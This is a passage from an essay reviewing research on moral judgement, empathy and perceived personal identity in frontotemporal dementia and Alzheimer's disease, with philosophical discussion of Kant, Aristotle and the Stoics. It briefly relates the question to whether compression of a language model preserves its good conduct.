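Here Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and ΔV is how much more attractive the patient finds the option with more of both. A patient with a κ of 0 cares only about the money, and one with a κ of 1 cares only about the shocks.

Aversion to harming others (κ) was lower by 0.33 in the behavioural variant, after adjustment for age, sex and cognitive score. For example, a patient with a κ of 0.70 would want at least 2.3 units of money for each extra shock to the other person, while a patient with a κ of 0.37 would accept 0.6. Patients with less aversion to harming others also broke more rules in daily life and were more callous, according to people who knew them. Their aversion to harm had no clear relation to their scores for attention and executive function (planning and mental control), which is more evidence that poor self-control is not the whole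 explanation.

The shocks were imaginary, and the researchers did not tell patients they were real. The experiment also had no healthy comparison group, so it cannot show that patients with Alzheimer's disease have kept a normal aversion to harm. Patients with the behavioural variant were also less averse to shocks for themselves, by almost the same amount (0.32). They may have become less sensitive to harm in general, or keener on money. κ cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it measures how much a patient minds shocks relative to how much they want money.

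### Knowing a rule and feeling its force

The simplest way to find out whether patients still know moral rules is to ask them. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* (Tavakolan Haghighi, Bertasini and colleagues, 2025) describes the Moral Behavior Inventory, a questionnaire on which people rate acts from "not wrong" to "severely wrong". Mario Mendez and two colleagues used it in 2005 with 26 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. Each group had 12 men and 14 women, and the average ages were 61, 64 and 62 respectively. A review by Capitani and colleagues reports that all three groups still knew moral norms.

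Mendez and his colleagues also gave participants two well-known dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can pull a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, which will kill him. Many people who would pull the switch refuse to push the man, and psychologists usually attribute this to a strong emotional reaction to the idea of attacking someone directly. All three groups could still make the impersonal judgement about the switch, but patients with frontotemporal dementia differed from the other two groups in the quick, emotional judgements that the footbridge dilemma prompts.

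A later study by Fong, Navarrete and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in 10 patients with the behavioural variant, 11 with Alzheimer's disease and 13 healthy people. Tavakolan Haghighi and colleagues report that 90% of the patients with the behavioural variant would push the man, compared with 45% of each of the other groups. Those with the behavioural variant also decided faster and reported less discomfort. The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly under stress. The footbridge aroused the other two groups more than the switch did, but the patients with the behavioural variant had the opposite pattern, according to *Emotion regulation and decision-making in persons with dementia*.

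Capitani and colleagues conclude that this pattern is typical. Patients with either disease usually still know moral norms, but aversion to harm mostly survives in Alzheimer's disease and weakens in the behavioural variant. The conclusion about Alzheimer's disease is less secure, because only seven of their 17 studies included Alzheimer's patients, while 12 included patients with the behavioural variant. Alzheimer's disease does affect moral reasoning. Torralva and colleagues (2000), in one of the seven studies, found that 25 patients did worse than 20 healthy people in an interview about moral problems. Patients with low scores tended to be poor at abstract reasoning, but they did not have more behavioural symptoms.

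Researchers call the decision to push the man "utilitarian" because it saves the most lives. But people might make that choice because they care about the five people on the track, or because killing one man does not trouble them. In *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (2017), Van den Stock, Stam and colleagues gave 13 patients and 19 healthy people a wider range of scenarios. Some were agonising, such as whether to smother your crying baby so that soldiers do not find and kill everyone in your hiding place. Patients answered these much as healthy people did. They differed on scenarios that most people find easy, such as whether to leave an injured hiker at the roadside because his blood would ruin your car's leather seats. Although leaving him is simply callous, the researchers counted it as a utilitarian answer too.

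Van den Stock and colleagues suggest that patients still react to a strong emotional signal but miss a weak one. Their evidence is weak, since the difference on the easier scenarios was significant only by a lenient test with no correction for multiple comparisons. Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with the footbridge results, because pushing a man to his death should produce a strong signal. A further complication is that the 26 patients with the behavioural variant studied by Strikwerda-Brown and colleagues (2021) made normal choices in moral dilemmas, but 61.5% of them said they felt "extremely good" after the most difficult ones.

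Other tests ask people to judge someone else's act, and vary what that person intended and what happened. Suppose a pharmacist gives a customer what she believes is poison, but the tablets are harmless. Another gives out tablets in good faith, but the factory filled the bottle wrongly and the customer falls ill. Most people would blame the first pharmacist more. Baez and colleagues (2014) tested 19 patients with the behavioural variant, who judged attempted harm more leniently and accidental harm more harshly than healthy people did. So a patient may know that poisoning people is wrong and still misjudge who is to blame.

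Even knowledge of norms may not be fully intact. Van den Stock and colleagues say that patients with the behavioural variant typically lose some knowledge of social conventions, and Strikwerda-Brown and colleagues found that patients with unusually positive feelings about their choices tended to know less about social norms. The tests may measure different things, since it is easier to say whether stealing is wrong than whether you may ask a new neighbour what she earns. Patients can probably still state basic moral rules, but they may be less reliable about the many small conventions that also protect other people's feelings.

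### What patients say about kindness

Patients with frontotemporal dementia do not always sound cold when researchers interview them at length. In *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023) argue that patients' explanations count against the idea that they make utilitarian choices because they lack concern for others. The researchers gave seven dilemmas to seven patients with mild dementia and seven healthy people, and asked them to explain their answers. Some dilemmas, such as whether to give blood repeatedly to save someone's life, tested generosity.

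The patients' choices were similar to the healthy group's. On a scale from 7 to 28, where lower scores are more utilitarian, the patients averaged 15.1 and the healthy people averaged 15.7. The patients often gave kindness and altruism as reasons for their choices. When the interviewer asked for the most important value they tried to live by, three patients mentioned kindness, compared with one healthy person. One patient answered, "To give love and receive love from other people."

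The patients' feelings were less typical. They mentioned joy ten times and guilt once, while healthy people mentioned joy twice and guilt five times. But patients mentioned sadness almost as often as healthy people did, so they had not lost all their negative feelings. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that feeling less guilt may make it easier to be impartial. Someone who feels less guilty about disappointing a relative may find it easier to help six strangers instead.

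Capitani and colleagues' review includes a similar case, Mr. U, a 58-year-old man in the early stages of the behavioural variant. His empathy had declined and he was poor at recognising emotions, but his moral reasoning was impartial and altruistic. Such cases are a good reason not to assume that every patient who makes a utilitarian choice is callous. However, Antoniou and colleagues had only seven patients, so they would probably have detected only a very large difference in scores. They also did not measure how anyone behaved in daily life.

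Five of the seven patients said they would not break a rule, while six of the seven healthy people said they might for a good enough reason. The Swedish records suggest that patients with the behavioural variant are unusually likely to break the law, the opposite of what these answers alone would lead us to expect. The records describe different patients, and some of those Antoniou and colleagues interviewed may have behaved well. But what patients say about rules is a poor guide to whether they will follow them.

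We can still learn something from the values patients state. A patient who says kindness matters most knows what kindness is, and probably does not see himself as someone who wants to hurt people. He may be sincere. But good will is an aim, and an aim should affect what someone does, at least when he notices a chance to act on it and nothing prevents him. A man who says he loves his daughter and then spends her savings may mean what he says but no longer be guided by it. He may also be repeating something he has said all his life. When the interviewer asked for reasons, patients gave 30 answers they could not explain properly, while the healthy group gave three.

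A better test is how a patient responds when someone points out that he has broken his own rules. If he still wants to treat people well but cannot control himself, we would expect him to be upset, try to make amends or accept help to avoid doing it again. Liljegren and colleagues report that several patients with frontotemporal dementia could say, when asked, that their criminal behaviour was inappropriate, but carried on anyway and found excuses for it. The man in Switzerland wrote a letter of apology to the person he had blackmailed and accepted that the complaint was justified. But the psychiatrists thought he had been unable to restrain himself mainly because his blunted emotions left him indifferent to the risks, so his lack of feeling and his lack of control may have been largely the same problem.

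### Where the damage falls

Capitani and colleagues link the changes in the behavioural variant to several connected brain regions, three of which are especially important. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps people weigh their options by how good or bad each one feels. The anterior insula, in a deep fold at the side of the brain, helps them notice bodily sensations such as a churning stomach. The amygdala, in the temporal lobe, responds to things that matter emotionally, such as a frightened face. Together these regions normally make the thought of hurting someone unpleasant, which discourages people from doing it. The behavioural variant damages these regions early, while early Alzheimer's disease leaves them relatively intact.

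Brain scans give this account some support. Van den Stock and colleagues found that patients who gave more callous answers to the easier scenarios had less tissue in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, even though the group as a whole had lost the most tissue in the temporal lobes. In Phan and colleagues' experiment, patients who were less averse to harming others had a thinner cortex in much the same region on the right side. These are correlations in small groups, but Haußmann and colleagues describe a study with similar evidence from 17 people who first broke the law after brain damage. The damage was in different places, but all of them were connected to a single network, which overlaps with regions that people use in moral decisions.

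Frontotemporal dementia is a group of diseases that affect conduct to different degrees. Each involves a build-up of abnormal protein in the brain. In the Swedish cohort, 58.7% of the 75 patients whose main abnormal protein was not tau had committed an offence, compared with 13.6% of the 44 patients whose main protein was tau. The lower figure is about the same as in Alzheimer's disease. Liljegren and colleagues think the location of the damage probably matters more than the type of protein. Many of the tau patients had diseases that mainly affect structures near the midline of the brain, including the brainstem. In the patients without tau as the main protein, the damage was mostly in the cortex, including areas that support empathy and control over behaviour.

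### Separable does not mean sturdier

If a disease destroys memory and spares moral feeling, that alone does not show that the two are separate. Remembering a list of words after ten minutes may be harder than disliking the thought of hurting someone, and any general decline would then affect memory first. The evidence is stronger if other patients lose moral feeling but still remember well, a pattern called a double dissociation, because the difficulty of the memory test cannot explain both results.

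Alzheimer's disease and the behavioural variant come close to a double dissociation. In the Giving Game study, Sturm and colleagues also asked participants to copy a figure and redraw it from memory ten minutes later. Healthy people averaged 11.9 out of 17 points, patients with the behavioural variant 9.1 and patients with Alzheimer's disease 3.7. Memory was much worse in Alzheimer's disease, but Phan and colleagues' experiment found lower aversion to harm in the behavioural variant.

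But those results come from different patients. In the Giving Game, the two patient groups did not differ significantly in generosity, so that study shows only half of the pattern. The behavioural variant also impairs memory. Van den Stock and colleagues' patients recalled about 30 words over five attempts to learn a list, compared with 51 for healthy people. The evidence suggests that the two diseases affect memory and moral feeling to different degrees, not that each disease affects only one of them.

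Narrow questionnaires can distinguish frontotemporal dementia from Alzheimer's disease. In Phan and colleagues' study, people who knew the patients gave those with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia an average of 14.5 for empathic concern, compared with 24.9 for those with Alzheimer's disease, a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. Broad personality questionnaires seem to contradict this, since they show no larger change in frontotemporal dementia than in Alzheimer's disease. One likely reason is that their agreeableness scores combine concern for others with qualities such as trust and compliance. A patient who no longer cares when his wife is ill, but is placid and trusts every stranger, might lose points for concern and keep them for trust and compliance.

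That gap may be exaggerated, because doctors use loss of empathy as one of the signs for diagnosing the behavioural variant. Patients who had kept their empathy were less likely to be diagnosed and join the study. The true difference in character is probably larger than the broad questionnaires suggest but smaller than the narrow ones do.

Even a perfect double dissociation would not show whether moral feeling withstands damage better than memory does. Researchers would need to study damage that affects the brain systems behind both equally, then compare the losses on a common scale. Neither disease provides that test, because each begins in regions that matter more for one than for the other. The implications of either disease for a compressed language model therefore depend partly on which parts of the model produce its good conduct, and on whether compression damages those parts more than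 the rest.

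## When families say "still the same person", does that show that character persisted?

It shows this only to a limited extent. Relatives who say this often seem to mean that they have noticed little change in the person's moral character, so their statement is another informant rating, with the usual weaknesses. People also tend to believe that others are good underneath, which could lead a loving family to see more surviving goodness than there is. On average, relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease report a substantial loss of identity, so Edith's family may not be typical.

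### From memory to moral character

Many philosophers have thought that memory makes someone the same person over time. In the seventeenth century, John Locke imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body, carrying the prince's awareness of his past. Locke thought everyone would see that this man was the prince, accountable only for what the prince had done. On this view, a woman who forgets her whole life has lost what made her the same person.

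Wagner (2022), in *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*, retells an objection by Thomas Reid. A boy is flogged for stealing an apple. He becomes a brave officer who remembers the flogging, and then an old general who remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. If memory determines identity, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the general is not the boy, which is a contradiction. Later accounts avoid this by relying on chains of connections, and often include more than memory. Gligorov and Langston (2021), in *Do You Remember Who You Are?*, describe Derek Parfit's version, in which lasting beliefs, desires and character also connect the stages of a life.

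Psychologists have instead asked what ordinary people think makes someone the same person. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) proposed that people treat moral traits as the most essential part of a person, ahead of memory. They tested this in five experiments with imaginary cases.

In one study, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who receives new brain tissue after a car crash. Depending on the version, he wakes up unchanged or has lost his ability to recognise objects, his desires, his memories or his moral conscience. Participants rated how far they agreed that he was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 if he was unchanged, 2.7 if he could not recognise objects, 3.7 if he had lost either his desires or his memories, and 4.8 if he had lost his conscience. Even the last figure is only a little past the neutral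 point of 4.

In another experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each remove a single trait, and rated how much the person would change, from 0% to 100%. Moral traits averaged 61%, other personality traits 52%, desires 40%, memories 39% and perception 38%. Losing memories of commuting to work scored 22%, but losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53%. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69%, above the average for moral traits. Advanced Alzheimer's disease can take away that ability, so even these results do not imply that a patient who stays kind will seem unchanged.

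The other three experiments gave similar results. When 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years, they judged that every moral change on the list would alter the friend's true self more than any non-moral change. When participants chose which traits would survive reincarnation, they picked honesty in 89% of trials and intelligence in 38%. Participants also thought moral traits were the most likely to move with a soul into a new body, whether or not they believed in souls.

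Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people keep track of who is who partly to know whom they can cooperate with, and that moral traits are the best guide to this. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), in *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, found some support for a social explanation. Their 103 participants thought that a stranger would change by 43% if he changed a widely shared moral belief, such as whether murder is wrong. The figure was 36% for a controversial moral belief, such as whether abortion is wrong, 36% for a memory, and 27% for a preference, such as a favourite colour. The difference between widely shared moral beliefs and memories was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In two further studies, the more participants expected a change to affect their relationships, the more they thought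 it would change identity.

*Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept Determine Which Changes Disrupt Personal Identity* offers another explanation, in which a trait matters to identity if people believe it is causally central to a person's other traits. One participant who read about Jim's amnesia reasoned this way, writing that without anything he had learned growing up, Jim would have a different character and would therefore be a different person. Someone who reasons like this would see severe memory loss as a threat to identity because they think it changes character.

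The 2014 results seem reliable. Feldman and Wong (2025) replicated them in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged* and added comparisons with ideology and religion. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists no failed attempts.

But no real pill removes someone's conscience and leaves everything else alone. Wagner argues that intuitions about impossible cases are a poor guide to the identity of real people. He is criticizing philosophers' theories of what identity is, but psychologists have a similar reason for caution, because people may react differently to a real husband than to an imaginary accountant.

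### What relatives said about real patients

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) therefore studied real patients by surveying 248 volunteers recruited through online support groups. Of the patients the volunteers described, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys control of movement and served as a comparison. Three-quarters of the volunteers were the patient's spouse or partner, and 79% saw the patient every day. On average, they had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier.

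The volunteers rated how much the patient had changed on 64 traits since the illness began, from −2 (shows the trait much less) to 2 (much more). The researchers picked out the 15 traits that people in an earlier survey had most closely associated with morality, including honesty, loyalty and compassion, and the 15 they had least associated with it, including curiosity, humour and intelligence. The volunteers also rated the severity of symptoms such as memory loss. To measure perceived identity, the researchers asked whether the volunteers still knew who the patient was, how deep the changes went, whether the patient was the same person underneath, and whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.

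The researchers used a structural equation model, which combines answers that tend to rise and fall together into one score, so that a careless answer to a single question matters less. The model then estimates how well each score predicts perceived identity change when the other predictors stay the same. In effect, it compares patients whose memory, language and mood are equally impaired but whose moral traits have changed by different amounts.

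The table shows the main results. A coefficient of 0.73 means that if two patients are alike except that one's moral change is a standard deviation greater, the model predicts 0.73 standard deviations more identity change for that patient. A coefficient near 0 means that the predictor adds almost nothing to the prediction.

| Predictor of identity change | All 248 patients | Frontotemporal dementia | Alzheimer's disease |
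|---|---|---|---|
| Moral change | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Memory loss | −0.03 | −0.10 | 0.28 |
| Language problems | 0.15 | −0.08 | −0.01 |

Moral change was by far the best predictor among all the patients, and the only significant one within each type of dementia. Change in the 15 least moral traits predicted almost nothing. Language problems had a small effect in the full group, perhaps because it is harder to recognise someone who can no longer express himself. For frontotemporal dementia, the researchers measured moral change by symptoms such as antisocial behaviour and reduced empathy, but they found the same results when they used traits instead.

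The paper gives two figures for moral change in Alzheimer's disease, 0.56 in the text and 0.517 in a table, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. The figure for memory loss is 0.28, about half as large, and it missed statistical significance (p = 0.097) in a sample of only 114. The true effect of memory loss could be zero or roughly as large as that of moral change. The full group is better evidence against a role for memory because it includes patients with ALS, who usually keep their memory, so memory loss varied more from patient to patient.

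### Identity also fell in Alzheimer's disease

The study found a strong link between moral change and identity change in patients with Alzheimer's disease, but that link does not show how much of either there was. It therefore does not show that patients keep their moral character and so their identity, as people sometimes conclude. For example, three daughters might rate their fathers' moral decline as slight, moderate and severe, and rate how far each is still the same person as 4, 3 and 2 out of 5. Moral change would then predict identity perfectly, even though all three fathers had got worse.

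The average answers to the four identity questions show how much the patients seemed to have changed.

| Question | Scale | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person underneath? | 1 to 5 | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Still know who the patient is? | 1 to 5 | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| How deep are the changes? | 0 to 100 | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Ever seems like a stranger? | 1 to 4 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |

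On every question, the average for Alzheimer's disease is closer to that for frontotemporal dementia than to that for ALS. When the researchers combined the four answers, patients with Alzheimer's disease had lost more identity than patients with ALS by 1.05 standard deviations, and patients with frontotemporal dementia had lost more than patients with Alzheimer's disease by 0.45. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient with Alzheimer's disease would seem more changed than one with ALS about 77 times in 100, and a patient with frontotemporal dementia would seem more changed than one with Alzheimer's disease about 62 times in 100.

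General disability does not explain these differences, because the volunteers thought the three illnesses interfered with daily life about equally. ALS is also not a perfect baseline, since many people with it have signs of frontotemporal dementia. That probably makes the gap between ALS and Alzheimer's disease smaller than it would be with a purely physical illness.

If patients seem different because of moral change, relatives must have noticed a good deal of it in Alzheimer's disease. That would fit the declines in kindness they report on personality questionnaires. Alternatively, something measured badly or left out of the model also makes these patients seem different. Neither explanation suggests that the typical patient's character survives intact.

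Gligorov and Langston use this research to argue that frontotemporal dementia is more likely than Alzheimer's disease to make people lose their sense of self. The results support that ranking, at least for other people's impressions, but the difference is one of degree.

However, a large minority of families probably did feel, like Edith's, that the person was still largely there. Relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease rated "same person underneath" 3.37 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.03. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, about 45% of these relatives chose 4 or 5, compared with about 29% for frontotemporal dementia.

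### The same relative answered every question

Each volunteer rated both the patient's moral traits and identity, so a general feeling about the patient could have influenced both ratings. A wife whose husband now feels like a stranger may rate him lower on loyalty, gratitude and generosity without thinking of anything specific he has done. The ratings of the 15 moral traits were very consistent (0.935 on a scale where 1 is perfect). That could mean that moral character tends to decline as a whole, or that relatives were mostly expressing one overall opinion.

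A general bad feeling should also have lowered the ratings for humour and intelligence, which people value highly. Yet changes in those traits did not predict identity change after adjustment for moral change. The bias could explain the result only if it affected moral traits in particular. This is possible, since a hurt wife is more likely to call her husband selfish than unimaginative.

Another problem is that the volunteers answered everything in a single survey. Strohminger and Nichols also found that patients with more moral change had worse relationships with their relatives, and that perceived identity change statistically accounted for this link. They concluded that moral change makes the patient seem like someone else, which then damages the relationship. They found weaker links when they tested the reverse order, in which a worse relationship makes the patient seem like someone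 else, but this comparison cannot settle which came first. Only repeated surveys could show whether relatives notice moral change before the patient starts to seem like someone else.

The sample may also be unrepresentative, because people who join support groups may be having a harder time than other families, and 21% of those who started the survey did not finish it. If the worst-affected families were the most likely to join, the averages exaggerate how much identity patients lose. This would matter less for the comparison between diseases, since all three groups came from the same kind of source.

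Lewis and Riley (2021), in *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced...*, asked a similar question with different measures. They gave questionnaires to 35 people who were caring for a husband or wife with dementia and had all been satisfied with the relationship before the illness. Their continuity measure covers whether the partner seems like the same person, but also whether the carer feels the same love and still feels part of a couple.

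Carers felt less continuity when the patient behaved in difficult ways towards others, had more trouble communicating, or needed more help with everyday tasks. Memory problems and depression had no significant link with continuity. The memory result agrees with the 2015 study, but the memory scale was not very reliable and a sample of 35 could easily miss a moderate effect. The need for practical help unexpectedly predicted less continuity, even after the researchers accounted for difficult behaviour. Strohminger and Nichols had compared everyday functioning across the three diseases but had not included it in their model. Losing ability may therefore weaken a spouse's sense of continuity even when the patient's character has not changed. A man who has to wash and dress his wife may feel more like her nurse than her husband, even if she is still kind.

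Interviews with carers also suggest that conduct matters a great deal to whether they see a relative as the same person. In *Navigating dementia care*, a study of families in Lima, a woman recalled that her husband had always been a loving, respectful gentleman until his behaviour changed completely. Other carers in the study spoke of "a different person". *Views on dementia among informal caregivers of people with dementia*, a review of qualitative studies, found similar remarks in research from several countries. Some carers had come to dislike a relative they now saw as manipulative, rude or selfish, and carers sometimes could not tell the person's personality from the symptoms of the disease.

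### A changed person or a different one

A woman who says that her husband is "not the same person" may mean that he has changed enormously, or that the man she married no longer exists. In the first case she is denying what philosophers call qualitative identity, or similarity, and in the second she is denying numerical identity, which means being one and the same person. Identical twins can be almost perfectly similar, but they are two people.

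In *Nothing Personal* (2018), Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue that many experiments on identity fail to distinguish becoming very different from becoming a different individual. They imagine Bob, who is kind at 20 but later robs shops and kicks dogs. Bob has become very different, but he has not died, and his date of birth is still the same.

De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, reply by reversing the story. If a cruel Bob becomes kind, he has changed just as much, yet people say he is still Bob. They conclude that people are judging more than similarity, and that many believe a person's essence is morally good. They also think that families who say a patient is gone mean something deeper than that he has changed a lot.

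In a reply printed with that letter, Starmans and Bloom accept that people react differently to the two stories. When someone becomes good, they say, people assume the goodness was there all along, so the change seems smaller. This does not show that anyone thinks the bad Bob is a new individual. They compare "no longer Gage", a remark about a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head, with "I'm just not myself today", which nobody takes literally.

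Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues tested this in *One—But Not the Same*. They retold the story of Jim's brain surgery with small changes, then asked 183 people whether he was still Jim and how many people the story described, apart from the doctors. Excluding 12 people who answered three or more, 93% counted one person when Jim had no conscience after surgery, and 91% when he had no memories. Participants also overwhelmingly agreed that the man who woke up had been born in Chicago, where Jim came from.

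The same participants were less willing to agree that he was "still Jim" when he had lost his conscience or his memories than when he was unchanged. So people can deny that someone is still Jim and yet think there has only ever been one man. The difference between losing conscience and losing memory was in the same direction as in the 2014 experiment, but it was smaller (0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.58) and not significant.

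*The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) tried to defend the earlier research by looking at what people think they owe someone who has changed. You have duties to your mother because of who she is, and you still have them if she dyes her hair or changes jobs. If people feel fewer duties towards a loved one who has lost his conscience, perhaps they really do think he is someone else.

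In their first study, 290 people imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a loved one and a stranger, and that there was only enough medicine to save one of the two patients. When both patients' minds were intact, 7% of participants chose to save neither, compared with 5% when both had lost their memories and 23% when both had lost their consciences. A second, preregistered study asked 288 people which patient they would take home and care for. Losing one's conscience reduced neither perceived identity nor the sense of duty more than losing one's memories did. The researchers could not explain why the results differed.

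Even the first study's result has another explanation. People may feel they owe less to someone who has become callous without doubting that he is the same person. A woman might stop lending money to a brother who has turned cruel but still call him her brother. In the story, patients without a conscience also no longer cared about the people they used to love, which is a reason to feel less attached to these patients.

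The evidence favours Starmans and Bloom, at least for short stories like these. Their conclusion makes families' remarks more useful as evidence about character. If "still the same person" meant only that the patient was the same individual, relatives could say it of almost any patient. *Withering Minds* cites and questions the philosopher Jeff McMahan's view that most people think we continue to exist even through dementia and a radical change of personality. Relatives may be telling us whether the patient is still kind if they mean that she is still similar in the ways that matter to them, but not if they mean only that she still exists.

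### Expecting goodness underneath

The belief that people are good at heart could also affect what families report. In experiments on the "true self", participants read about someone whose behaviour changes, then judge whether the change reflects who that person really is. They are more likely to say it does when the change is for the better. Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of the original studies, published by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe in 2014. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self* reports that the effect appeared again but was about half as large (a partial eta squared of 0.20, compared with 0.39). People also tend to see in others' true selves whatever they themselves regard as morally or politically good, according to Peer Community In, a scientific reviewing platform.

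Suppose a man with Alzheimer's disease thanks his daughter at breakfast and insults her at lunch. If she believes he is good underneath, she may attribute the thanks to him and the insult to the disease. She may be right about the insult, but the disease could also have helped cause the thanks by making him more placid or more likely to mirror her mood. If she treats only his bad behaviour as a symptom, she will go on thinking he is the same good man however his behaviour changes.

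One question in the 2015 study may have encouraged this by asking relatives to disregard the severity of the illness and say how much the patient was the same person "underneath". The other three questions did not use that word but gave the same ranking of the diseases. The belief also did not hide all change, since relatives reported a lot of it in Alzheimer's disease.

The same belief could make a real improvement look like continuity. Nina Strohminger recalls a woman who became nicer as she declined. The family of someone like her may feel they are finally seeing who she always was, and say she is still herself. In frontotemporal dementia, the belief may have the opposite effect. People who think goodness is a person's essence may feel that a husband who has become callous is gone altogether, even if much else about him is the same.

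These experiments used brief stories about other people, and none measured how strongly the belief affects relatives of patients. Researchers could reduce its influence by asking about particular acts before asking about identity. A daughter could report whether her father comforted anyone last month, or took something that was not his, and how often he did such things before he was ill. She might still remember the past too favorably, but her answers would depend less on what she believes he is like deep down.

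## Can a person keep a good will after losing the judgement to act on it?

A person can probably keep the aim of doing right by others after losing much of the judgement needed to achieve it, but not after losing all understanding. She must still grasp, at least roughly, that other people can suffer and that what she does affects them. Philosophers disagree about whether what remains counts as virtue. Research on generosity in old age raises the same problem, because a large gift to a stranger can come from kindness, poor judgement or both.

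### What Kant claimed for a good will

Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), better known as the *Groundwork*, argued that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, courage and self-control are usually good too, but they make a villain more dangerous. A good will keeps its full worth, and would still shine "like a jewel", even if bad luck or a lack of natural gifts prevented it from achieving anything. *The Good Will*, a modern commentary, adds that on Kant's view even bad results do not reduce its goodness, provided the person did not will them. A man who runs to save a drowning child and arrives too late has as good a will as one who arrives in time.

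Kant's claim is about what a good will is worth, not how long it lasts. He did not argue that a good will survives damage to reason, and his definition of the will suggests that it would not. He wrote that "the will is nothing but practical reason", by which he meant the ability to act on principles and not only on impulse. On this definition, a disease that destroys that ability also destroys the will.

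Kant also held that a person with a good will uses every means in her power, however few, rather than merely wishing. A grandmother who has forgotten what comforts her grandson could still meet this condition by trying a song and then a biscuit. She would not meet it if she felt sorry for him but did nothing when she could do something.

Kant thought that willing well took little cleverness. An inexperienced person need only ask whether she could want everyone to act on her principle. Suppose she is short of money and considers making a promise she does not intend to keep. If everyone in difficulty did that, nobody would believe promises, and hers would be useless. Kant believed that ordinary people use this standard without putting it so abstractly. But he also said that people need judgement, sharpened by experience, to recognise which cases a moral law covers. A woman with Alzheimer's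 disease may still believe that she must keep her promises but not remember that she has made one.

Families who call a patient kind often mean that she is warm, and Kant gave warmth no moral worth of its own. He imagined a generous man who loses his sympathy for others through grief but makes himself help them because it is his duty. Kant thought the man's help had real moral worth only then. By this standard, affection alone does not show that a patient with Alzheimer's disease has a good will. A patient with frontotemporal dementia who felt nothing for others could still have one if he kept helping them from duty, although records of these patients' conduct suggest that many do not. If good will means the aim of doing right by others, it can include help given from sympathy as well as from duty.

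### Kindness without practical wisdom

Aristotle thought that nobody could be fully good without practical wisdom, which itself requires being good. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he wrote that virtue makes us aim at the right target and practical wisdom makes us choose the right means. He distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which helps people reach bad goals as well as good ones.

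Aristotle used the term "natural virtue" for a good tendency that lacks practical wisdom. People can be inclined from birth to be fair, brave or self-controlled, and he thought that children and animals have such tendencies too. Without reason to guide them, these tendencies can do harm, just as a strong man who cannot see may fall badly.

Imagine a retired nurse with Alzheimer's disease who sees another resident of her care home shivering and brings him a blanket. The next day he looks unwell, so she gives him her own heart tablets. She wants to help him both times. Aristotle would probably credit her with natural virtue but not full virtue, even when she brought the blanket.

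Aristotle said that when people with natural virtue acquire reason and become fully virtuous, their state remains similar but their actions change. He did not discuss the reverse, but if dementia takes away practical wisdom, it could return someone to a state like natural virtue, in which she is recognisably kind but no longer reliable. Her children could then say that she is as kind as ever but still lock up her medication because they don't trust her judgement.

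His account also implies that losing judgement would affect every virtue at once. One person may be born brave and another fair, but the full virtues come together because the same practical wisdom guides them all. Patients who lost that wisdom to disease would therefore no longer be fully brave or fully fair, though they could still have different good tendencies, depending on what they were like before.

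The Stoics came closer to asking whether an illness can destroy virtue. Cleanthes and Chrysippus, successive heads of the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, disagreed about whether virtue could be lost. According to Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (translated 1925), Chrysippus held that drunkenness or melancholy could make a person lose it, while Cleanthes held that nobody could, because a virtuous person's grasp of the truth is too certain. Ancient doctors used "melancholy" for an illness that they blamed on black bile and that could include madness.

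Neither man separated a good aim from the ability to act on it. As Diogenes Laertius explains, the Stoics thought a virtuous person can both discover what he should do and do it. They also thought there was nothing between virtue and vice, just as a stick is either straight or crooked.

Chrysippus has a better case here than Cleanthes, who assumed that a virtuous person's certainty would last. Cleanthes' argument works for temptation, since a bribe should not make a woman doubt that betraying a friend is wrong if she is certain of it. But a disease of the brain can damage that certainty. Alzheimer's disease can leave a man unsure who his wife is, so it could presumably also weaken his grasp of what he owes her. The evidence from dementia suggests, however, that people lose kindness and judgement by degrees, not all at once as the Stoics' comparison of virtue and vice to straight and crooked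 sticks would imply.

### Earlier values and present ones

Modern philosophers have asked what carers should do when a patient's present wishes conflict with the values she held before her illness. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student visited regularly. She enjoyed mystery novels, although her place in the book seemed to change at random, and she was one of the happiest people the student had known. Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a document years earlier refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. He asked whether doctors should let her die if she now caught pneumonia.

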